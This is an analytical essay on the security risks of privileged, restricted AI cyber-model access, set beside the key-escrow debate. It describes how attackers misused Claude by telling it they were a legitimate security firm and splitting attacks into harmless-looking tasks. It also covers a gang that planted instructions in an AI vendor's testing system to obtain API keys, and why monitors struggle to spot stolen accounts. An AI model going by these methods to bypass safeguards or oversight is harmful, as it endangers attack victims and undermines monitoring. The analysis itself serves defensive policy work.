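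Cyber Security News' *Anthropic's Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing* (2026) claims that within hours, somebody was selling access to the model through a Chinese proxy service, which passes customers' requests through accounts that the seller controls. The seller reportedly charged $16 per million input tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI companies charge. Anthropic then reportedly paused access for most of the testers while it investigated.

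The article attributes the resale only to unspecified "reports". VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* found no statement by Anthropic confirming the model, the resale or the pause. TestingCatalog's account mentions the testers but no resale. The story is therefore unconfirmed, and even if true, it concerns a test model, not the Mythos Preview accounts that Glasswing members held.

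The alleged seller's asking price, if genuine, was 64% of the official input price for Mythos Preview, the nearest comparable model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the official price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Cyber Security News nevertheless called the asking price a premium over Anthropic's standard rates.

Resellers of ordinary Claude models charge much less. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* found prices as low as 10% of the official rate. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 resellers, and the cheapest typically sold at 97.8% below the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, about $60. If buyers really paid $16 for Oceanus, the restricted model sold for a far larger share of its official price than the public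 models did, as premise 2 of the escrow argument predicts.

But an advertised price doesn't show that the seller had the model. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes how CISPA, a German research centre, tested a proxy that claimed to offer Google's Gemini 2.5. The proxy answered 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with almost 84% for the model served by Google. A reseller could pass off a weaker model as Oceanus even more easily, because almost no buyer would have used the real one.

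### What thieves do with ordinary accounts

#### Stolen keys

The clearest case of criminals selling abilities that a provider had blocked is a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' login credentials exposed on public websites and used them to get into AI services, including the Azure service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. They altered what the services would do and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content, such as sexual images of celebrities.

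Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several prices, and customers made the images. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and seized a website the network depended on. In February 2025, it named four men, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Members began to blame one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. According to one tip the lawyers received, a single proxy had over 3,500 users, though Microsoft didn't vouch for the number.

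None of these thieves needed a privileged account. They got ordinary credentials for almost nothing and bypassed the filters separately, much as an attacker today might jailbreak a public model instead of stealing a Mythos account. However, those filters were for images, so the case is weak evidence of how hard it is to get past the cyber filters of 2026. It is better evidence about resale. A thief who lacks the skill or nerve to use a stolen account can sell it to someone who has both, which means many more people may be able to misuse a privileged account than to steal one.

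Cheap access to ordinary models was still on sale in 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), researchers at the login company Okta found more than half a dozen such services advertised on criminal forums and messaging platforms in August. One, Poison Claude, offered public models such as Opus 4.8 by exploiting free credits for new customers of Amazon's cloud. An occupant of a Beijing office building told The Information, for *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and similar models. Many of the buyers are developers in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. They want a low-priced coding assistant and would have no particular use for a privileged account.

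#### Fraudulent accounts

Some people use such proxies to try to copy the model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

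| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 in all |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 in all |
| Alibaba (April 22 to June 5, 2026) | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

These figures come from Anthropic, which supports the export controls on AI chips that such accusations help to justify. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters, which had seen the letter.

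Alibaba's alleged campaign began two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its operators could in principle have targeted a privileged account, but a large distillation campaign through so few users would be slow or conspicuous. Anthropic's figures work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which any busy programmer might reach. At that rate, a Red Team Access customer with 75 users would need about 40 years to send the campaign's 28.8 million requests. A program could send them much faster, but the traffic would attract attention. A campaign the size of DeepSeek's would take the same 75 users only eleven weeks, so a user limit is much weaker protection against someone who wants a small, carefully chosen set of answers.

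Ordinary accounts are also easy to replace. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place, so the network had no single point of failure. A thief who relies on one privileged account loses all access when the provider closes it.

Anthropic catches distillation campaigns largely by looking for patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. A thief who uses one stolen account to write a few exploits leaves no such pattern, so experience with distillation may not help much in finding that thief.

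Attackers can switch quickly to a better model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This fits the earlier suggestion that access is most valuable just after a release.

#### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a small number of decision points. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details that didn't work.

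The hackers divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them.

This is the strongest evidence that capable attackers can do without privileged access, because the group had a government behind it and still used ordinary accounts. But Anthropic had no privileged cyber tier in 2025, so there was no better account to steal. The same is true of Storm-2139. Public models now refuse or redirect much of the work these hackers needed, so a group trying the same thing at the end of 2026 would have to find a jailbreak, make do with an open-weight model or get hold of a verified account. So far, attackers have chosen the easiest access that met their needs,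 and for most of that time ordinary accounts were enough.

### Test environments

The outside companies that test models deserve more attention than they get in the published access terms. The April intruders got in through one of them, and the alleged seller in June supposedly got access through a testing programme. A third set of incidents also involved an outside tester, though nobody stole anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same partner, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

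The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic describes this as standard for this kind of test. An evaluator's access may therefore be as powerful as any customer's.

The incidents are also relevant to how quickly a provider would notice a theft. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents on July 30. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had the records of the January incident for about seven months before anyone recognised it. The company may watch customer accounts more closely than these tests, but having the records does not guarantee that a provider would close a stolen account within 72 hours.

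### Which routes the present rules would close

| Route | Most relevant rule now | Would the rule have closed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' exposed keys (Storm-2139) | Anthropic replaces long-lived keys in its privileged tiers | Largely, for privileged accounts; ordinary accounts can still use such keys |
| Thousands of fraudulent accounts | Identity or business checks | Largely, for privileged accounts; ordinary ones remain exposed |
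| A false story told to the model (2025) | Stronger filters; proof of offensive security work for the upper tiers | Probably, unless the group had a convincing front company |
| A tester who resells access (alleged, June 2026) | Background checks, user limits, monitoring | Not reliably |
| A contractor's credentials (April 2026) | Named users, background checks, phishing-resistant login | Probably not |

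The rules work best against outsiders. A key copied from a public website would stop working within a week under Anthropic's seven-day limit. Identity checks make it expensive to open thousands of accounts, although grey-market middlemen already hijack other people's identities to resell ordinary access. Applicants for Red Team Access have to prove to Anthropic that they work for a security firm, whereas the hackers of 2025 only had to tell Claude that they did. A government could set up a real security firm to get access, but that takes time and leaves records.

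A willing insider is much harder to stop than a stranger with a stolen password. A hardware key blocks the stranger, but an insider can sign in for others, and the contractor in the April case appears to have helped the group. OpenAI's rule that customers of GPT-6 Cyber must register their internet addresses might have stopped forum members from connecting from home, but they could have got around it by sending their requests through the contractor's computer.

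Monitoring might catch a reseller, because the account would suddenly be doing unrelated work for many strangers. Monitoring used to be weakest for customers whose data Anthropic didn't keep, but in September Anthropic introduced a system that automatically checks for misuse without retaining their data, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. An intruder who asked only for harmless work, as the April group reportedly did, might still go undetected.

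The more direct remedy for the April breach is to give each person permission to use only particular models. Kyars (2026), a blogger who pieced together the public accounts, argued that permission seemed to be granted to the vendor's whole environment or evaluation account, so anyone inside who could find Mythos Preview could use it. If so, a contractor hired to test one model could open another. Checking each user's permission for each model would have kept the group out unless the contractor was cleared for Mythos Preview.

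It isn't clear that the customer rules would have applied to that contractor. They bind organisations that apply for privileged access, while a company that Anthropic hires to test its models works under a separate contract. Anthropic has been stricter about intermediaries for its customers. Specialized Access, the highest tier, is not available through other companies' platforms, according to Anthropic's instructions for applicants. Customers can still use Defense Access and Red Team Access through coding tools and other apps built on Claude, so the security of those accounts depends partly on the app's operator.

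## How a stolen AI account differs from a stolen escrow key

Premise 4 was that a successful theft harms many third parties and is hard to stop. Stealing the agent's private key would have met both conditions in the worst escrow designs. A thief with a privileged AI account is in a weaker position, mainly because the model stays on the provider's machines.

| | Escrow agent's private key | Privileged AI account | Does the objection carry over? |
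|---|---|---|---|
| Must the thief stay connected? | No, a copy works offline | Yes, for every request | No |
| Can anyone see the use? | No | The provider can, if it looks | Partly |
| Can anyone withdraw it? | Only for future messages | Yes, but not the exploits already written | Partly |
| Does it expose past data? | Every message the thief has recorded | Saved conversations at most | Mostly not |
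| How much can the thief do in an hour? | Decrypt more than anyone could record | A few attack tasks, within the account's limits | Only weakly |
| Who is harmed? | The agent's customers and the people they talk to | Mostly strangers | Yes, and more strongly |

### What the thief can do

A decryption key is a number, and a copy of it works anywhere. A stolen account works only while the provider keeps it active, and every exploit the thief requests passes through computers the provider can search. That makes the account more like a stolen signing key, whose misuse investigators can sometimes find. But the provider still has to notice the misuse, and in the Storm-0558 case a victim noticed it rather than Microsoft.

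Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw privileged access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Closing a stolen AI account immediately stops the thief from using it for new work. An escrow agent can replace a stolen key too, but that protects only new messages, since the thief can still read everything recorded under the old key. Closing an account doesn't remove the exploits the thief has already saved, which was the NSA's problem with EternalBlue. But those exploits become less useful as people install fixes, whereas a message stays exposed once the thief has read it. This part of the objection therefore still applies to AI accounts, but less strongly, and how much less depends on how quickly potential victims update their software.

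The escrow critics' worry about old messages mostly doesn't apply to AI accounts. An API key normally lets a thief send new requests but not read the owner's earlier ones. A thief who logs in as the owner may find saved conversations, and a security team's conversations could describe unfixed holes in its own network. The damage would be limited to the team's employer and whoever depends on it.

The two thefts differ most in speed. With a stolen escrow key, a modern laptop can decrypt roughly a gigabyte per second. Phone speech compressed to 8 kilobits per second takes up one kilobyte per second, so in an hour the laptop could decrypt about 114 years of calls, which is more than the thief would have. A thief with a stolen AI account produces attacks far more slowly and faces usage limits. On Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans, the Mythos and Fable models together can use up to half of the weekly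 allowance. After that, the owner pays for extra credits and may notice the bill.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers the company caught between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, news outlets and think tanks, entirely on stolen API keys. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations, or about one every two days, using ordinary Claude models. Someone with a privileged account would presumably work faster, but still far more slowly than someone decrypting data with a stolen escrow key.

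The AI case is worse in one respect, because strangers bear most of the harm. An escrow agent's customers can complain, sue or leave, so the agent has a reason to protect their keys. The activist's victims had no connection with the owners of the stolen API keys. They included people in about 140,000 records copied from a platform for managing political campaigns. Some of those records listed people's political opinions. The owners of the keys paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under their names, which helped hide the activist. A company deciding how much to spend on protecting its Red Team account therefore has less reason to be careful than an escrow agent, unless the provider forces it to be.

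### Telling a thief from a tester

A request for a working exploit is a warning sign from an ordinary user but routine from a Red Team customer. In June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of Mythos's cyber abilities. It released a filtered model to the public soon afterwards, but public filtering is easier because the filter can block dangerous work for everyone. A monitor for the privileged tiers has to allow that work and distinguish legitimate users from illegitimate ones.

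Detecting stolen accounts is hard because nearly all the users are honest. Suppose there are 10,000 privileged users, and thieves control five of their accounts on a given day. A very good monitor might flag 90% of the stolen accounts and only 1% of the honest ones. It would still raise about 100 false alarms and only 4 or 5 correct ones, so roughly 96% would be false. If each alarm took an hour to check, the work would occupy 13 people full time. A reviewer who has just cleared fifty genuine testers will probably also clear a thief with a plausible story.

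Anthropic's rules on what a customer may test make a stolen account a little easier to spot. By default, approval covers work on the customer's own code, products and infrastructure, and a firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate approval. A hospital's account that starts attacking a bank's website should therefore stand out. However, the default also covers bug bounty research, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their products. Most organisations also run the same browsers and operating systems, so a thief who asks for a Firefox exploit looks just like an employee checking whether the hospital's laptops are safe.

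A login from an unusual place or at an unusual hour is often a better sign that an account is stolen than the request itself. The French-speaking activist seems to have known this, and built a tool that tested stolen keys and rotated between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'.

### How quickly providers notice

The same Anthropic report has some of the best public evidence on how long thieves keep their access. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment, used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That is about seven times the 72 hours that the earlier price calculation assumed a provider would take to close a stolen account. The activist's month is the other useful figure for how long access lasts.

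Neither figure is an average. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and a theft that ended within an hour wouldn't have been notable. All the thieves used ordinary accounts, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in that period. Anthropic may well watch the privileged tiers more closely, but malicious cyber activity stands out more on an ordinary account than it would on one licensed for attack work.

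Even a fast response could come too late. In one ShinyHunters break-in, the intruders used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Closing every stolen account within 20 hours would have removed the profit in the earlier example, but a thief could still complete the first of these break-ins and most of the second in that time.

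### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A theft is even harder to notice when nobody keeps records. Some privileged customers have zero data retention, which means that software checks each exchange with the model and then discards it. On Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting AI models, Anthropic currently opens its cyber programme only to organisations with this exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that the programme normally requires. Anthropic therefore doesn't keep records for any Bedrock customer in the programme.

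On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that checking each exchange separately isn't enough, because a sophisticated attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts. Stolen credentials are also difficult to detect without watching for changes in behaviour over time, so Anthropic had started keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept because their rules restrict who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports.

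With all its options switched on, the new system works like this:

1. Records of the customer's activity go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys.
2. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of the traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological attack capabilities and signs of stolen credentials.
3. When the software finds something, it sends a flag to the customer.
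4. The customer's staff investigate, and nobody at Anthropic has to look.

Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn, but the rules of its cyber programme still listed it as unavailable at the start of December. Until it's ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retained. OpenAI announced its own version, Private Safety Processing, in August. It is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping any prompts or answers (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

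Anthropic's design is better than a monitor with no memory, but it sends the warning to the organisation the thief has just broken into. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If a firm's security staff leave at six on Friday evening and return at nine on Monday morning, a flag could wait 63 hours. Large banks have people on duty all night, but a small firm of penetration testers might not. A thief who controls an administrator's account might also be able to dismiss the flag or delete the logs, and the person who receives the flag might be a dishonest employee. Automatically suspending the account until somebody responds would fix much of this, but it would sometimes lock out honest defenders during an emergency.

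### Model weights

Critics of escrow worried most about a store that a thief could copy once and then use in private for years. AI companies have stores like that too, but in their own systems rather than in customers' accounts. The most obvious is the model weights, because the provider can't monitor or control a stolen copy. In April, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the security expert Alex Stamos on a future in which ransomware gangs find and exploit bugs "without leaving traces for law enforcement". A gang with stolen weights and enough computing power would be able to do that immediately.

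A thief who reached the provider's weights might also get models that no account can use. *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in lab tests, one such model built five working exploit chains, each combining several flaws, against targets including Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux. Software makers have since fixed the flaws Anthropic reported, but someone with a copy of the model could use it to look for others.

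The usual yardstick for protecting weights is a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND. It defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker each should stop:

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
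| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND considered level 5 out of reach at the time. Governments carried out most of the older breaches. A company that reached level 3 would be safe from most thieves but not from a group like Storm-0558.

Model weights are large files, so a company can slow their theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief who can send out 100 megabits per second needs about 44 hours to copy them. At one megabit per second the thief needs 185 days, which gives the company far longer to notice. A cap can't protect an escrow key, because the key is short enough to write down on a piece of paper.

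Outsiders have little evidence of how secure the weights are in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 21% on the part that includes preventing model theft, but that part also covers misuse filters and other safeguards. The score reflects what companies have promised in writing, and a company might protect its weights much better or much worse than its policy suggests.

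Criminals have at least started looking for unreleased models. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking gang that had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms for money. The gang planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then handed over the vendor's API keys. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model, but it tried more than a dozen routes and all failed. The gang wanted to use the model and may never have considered copying it. Still, the case supports premise 3, because thieves who worked for money deliberately went after restricted AI access.

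The objection to key escrow applies almost fully to stolen model weights, except that stealing weights doesn't expose past data. But the weights would exist even without privileged tiers, so the objection is to building such a model and keeping it on a server.

### Stores of unpatched flaws

A thief who steals a list of unfixed flaws doesn't need a model. Anthropic has been building such a list since it began using Claude to scan open-source software, the freely shared code that most other software depends on. Outside security firms check some of the results, and Anthropic reports the flaws privately to the code's maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 8, 2026) reported that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had managed to check only about 6,000.

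Less than four weeks later the total was close to 38,000. Anthropic (2026) publishes the figures on a dashboard:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without the outside check | 3,225 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

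That leaves 4,458 findings that maintainers had heard about but apparently not fixed. Anthropic also had confirmed flaws that it lacked the capacity to report. There were at most 4,147 of these, which is the number of confirmed flaws minus the number of checked reports. The true number is probably much lower, because many findings turned out to be duplicates.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted differently, using the public ledger in which Anthropic lists some of its findings individually. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). A flaw's details appear in the ledger only when its disclosure window closes, which probably explains most of the difference between 217 fixes and 629. On either count, unfixed findings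 far outnumber fixed ones.

For each flaw, Anthropic's ledger gives a hash, a short code computed from the full record. Anyone can use the hash later to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the record, but nobody can work backwards from it to the flaw, so the ledger is no use to a thief. A thief would want the full records. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists their contents, which include the project's name, the flaw's location in the code, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. A thief could steal a few of these findings from the six outside firms or the maintainers of 680 projects who handle some of them, but Anthropic's own systems are the obvious place to steal them all.

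It's unclear how many of the 4,458 unfixed findings a thief could use. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. At the same rate, about 20 of the unfixed findings would be useful. The real number could be much higher, since most of the 442 probably had fixes by the time attackers heard of them, while the thief would have instructions for unfixed flaws. But many of the findings may be useless. The maintainer of curl examined 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner and decided that 19 weren't security flaws. He confirmed six as minor and hadn't yet settled the other nine.

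Stored flaws also lose their value when somebody else finds and fixes them. In September VulnCheck found 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates don't seem to be further evidence that outsiders are finding the same flaws, though Garrity later read them that way. Anthropic defines a duplicate as an entry that matches another of its own findings.

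This collection resembles an escrow database more closely than a privileged account does. A single break-in would be enough to steal it, the thief could use the contents offline, and the people harmed would be users of the affected software who had never dealt with Anthropic. It's also more dangerous than the advance warnings Microsoft gives to MAPP members, because those usually arrive only a day or so before the release of a fix that already exists. The main difference from escrow is that Anthropic wants to empty the collection. Its new scanning service, which Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes as an optional fast track, sends reports straight to projects that enrol, without waiting for a human check. This shortens the time Anthropic holds a flaw before reporting it, but leaves volunteers to sort the real flaws from the rest, as happened at curl.

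Anthropic's list includes only some of the flaws found through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports at least 129,000 flaws verified through the project, most of which the partners presumably found in their own software. Outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Each company keeps the list of flaws in its own software, which limits what one theft could take. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that finding these flaws hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

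Restricting the model keeps these lists in fewer hands, which is the concentration that critics of escrow warned about. But if everyone had the model, attackers could make their own lists and wouldn't need to steal one.

### Prompts and identity documents

Retaining prompts brings back the problem of lost forward secrecy. If a provider keeps *R* days of records and an intruder stays in its systems unnoticed for *T* days, the intruder can read *R + T* days of customers' work. Retention accounts for a much larger share of that total when the intrusion is short. With Anthropic's 30-day rule, an intruder who stays a week can read 37 days of work, 30 of them only because of the rule. An intruder who stays seven months, as at Vodafone Greece, can read about 240 days, 210 of which would have been exposed without the rule.

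Privileged customers' records would be especially useful to an attacker because they could contain working exploits and descriptions of the customers' own weak points. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, each customer's records sit in its own cloud account, so one break-in at Anthropic should no longer expose all of them. But a central store makes it easier to spot an attacker who spreads work over many customers' accounts, which is the reason Anthropic gave for keeping data in the first place. How well Anthropic can still do this will depend on what its software is allowed to retain about one customer while it checks another.

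Public users' prompts are in the same position, since the 30-day rule began with the public Fable 5. Identity documents are different, because they are on file only as a result of the vetting. An individual who applies to Anthropic's cyber programme needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house red team names its leader and gives its approximate size, as well as providing the evidence of its work described earlier. Anyone who stole these files would know who has dangerous access and have enough detail to send them convincing phishing emails. The theft would also be harder to remedy than that of a password, because testers can't change their faces.

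Most of the direct harm would fall on the applicants, so such a theft wouldn't be systemic unless the thief used it to get into their accounts. The Russian-speaking gang that wanted a pre-release Claude model has already used a method that might provide that access. It sent victims to fake verification pages that passed everything on to a real identity check, and when the victims completed the check, the gang kept their documents and the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has tried this on applicants to its programme. If someone did, a hardware key might not help, because an applicant can go through the identity check before setting one up.

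## Dependence on a single gatekeeper

Restricted access can create systemic risk even if no attacker steals the capability, because defenders depend on the company that provides it. If thousands of security teams get their best tool from the same company, a single decision or failure there can take it away from all of them on the same day. The people those teams protect would then be less safe, even if they had never heard of the company.

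Key escrow hardly posed this danger to ordinary users. If the two agencies holding Clipper's keys had shut down, people could still have made encrypted calls, and only investigators would have lost the ability to decrypt them. A hospital's security team with a privileged AI account is in the investigators' position, because it can do certain work only while someone else grants it access.

### The export-control order

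Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. That Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence to supply either model outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. The government relied on export controls, which it had also used in the 1990s to push companies towards the Clipper chip. TechSpot reports that it had never applied them to an AI model before.

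The order left Americans free to use both models, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

An official told Axios that the government acted because another company had reported a jailbreak. The government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and the official said the models had to stay locked until it had hardened its own national security systems. The other company was Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. If that finding is right,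 the jailbreak was a weak reason to withdraw the models.

Some early users kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which about 200 organisations had been allowed to use. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two of them, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. The US order covered only the newer models, so whether a defender kept access depended on which version it had rather than how badly it needed it.

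Allies got no exemption. The British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union had to negotiate with the White House over a private company's product. Park (2026) reports in *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* that South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing when the order came.

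ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had probably lost promised access rather than a working account, although both Constantin and The Next Web describe it as cut off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic would let ENISA into Glasswing, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that the two were still due to discuss access after the order. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's offer, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The order caused only part of that delay, because the two sides also spent months negotiating the terms.

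On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls completely on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over who else could have Mythos 5. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, version 5.1 was already out, and ENISA didn't have it.

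As the dispute ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. The government also influenced access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to SecurityWeek, only customers the government had approved could use GPT-5.6 Sol for a time.

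### Effects on defensive work

The most specific evidence of harm comes from the US government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous sources saying that parts of the National Security Agency had lost the model, which could disrupt some of its work. The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams, who attack its own networks to find weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos because their permission came through Glasswing. If that is right, an order meant partly to buy time to secure government systems took the model away from people testing those systems.

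Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", as The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports. But they also argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" but not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. The second argument weakens the first, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little from a shutdown, just as attackers gain little from a jailbreak. The organiser, Alex Stamos, had a separate worry that doesn't depend on how good Mythos was. He thought the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive research, which might discourage companies from building such tools at all.

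Defenders had substitutes for Mythos. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, said a company without Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on its code. The security company Aisle had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview had found one. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and an early version of Mythos Preview in 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The stronger version that AISI tested later succeeded in 6, so a team switching to GPT-5.5 would still have lost some capability.

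Glasswing's first 50 or so organisations found about 10,000 serious flaws in two months. At that rate, the 18-day shutdown would have delayed roughly 3,000 discoveries, though the real number was probably much smaller because some of those organisations kept Mythos Preview. Maintainers were also fixing flaws much more slowly than Anthropic was reporting them, so most of the delayed reports would have joined a queue anyway. The shutdown would have mattered more to a red team with a test booked for June 15 or a company dealing with a break-in.

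None of these accounts links the shutdown to a missed flaw or a successful attack. Some defenders also faced delays unrelated to the order. CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only around June 10, two months after its launch. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that a week later the White House still hadn't set clear rules for using it.

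### Mistakes, insiders and a shared supplier

The dispute was about access to Mythos as well as the jailbreak. White House officials told The Washington Post that the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos. SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, which summarises the Post's article, says Anthropic then added about 50 more and did not name them for several days. Officials checking the additions found a Korean phone company that they suspected of links to China. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that the loss of trust in Anthropic's management eventually led to the ban.

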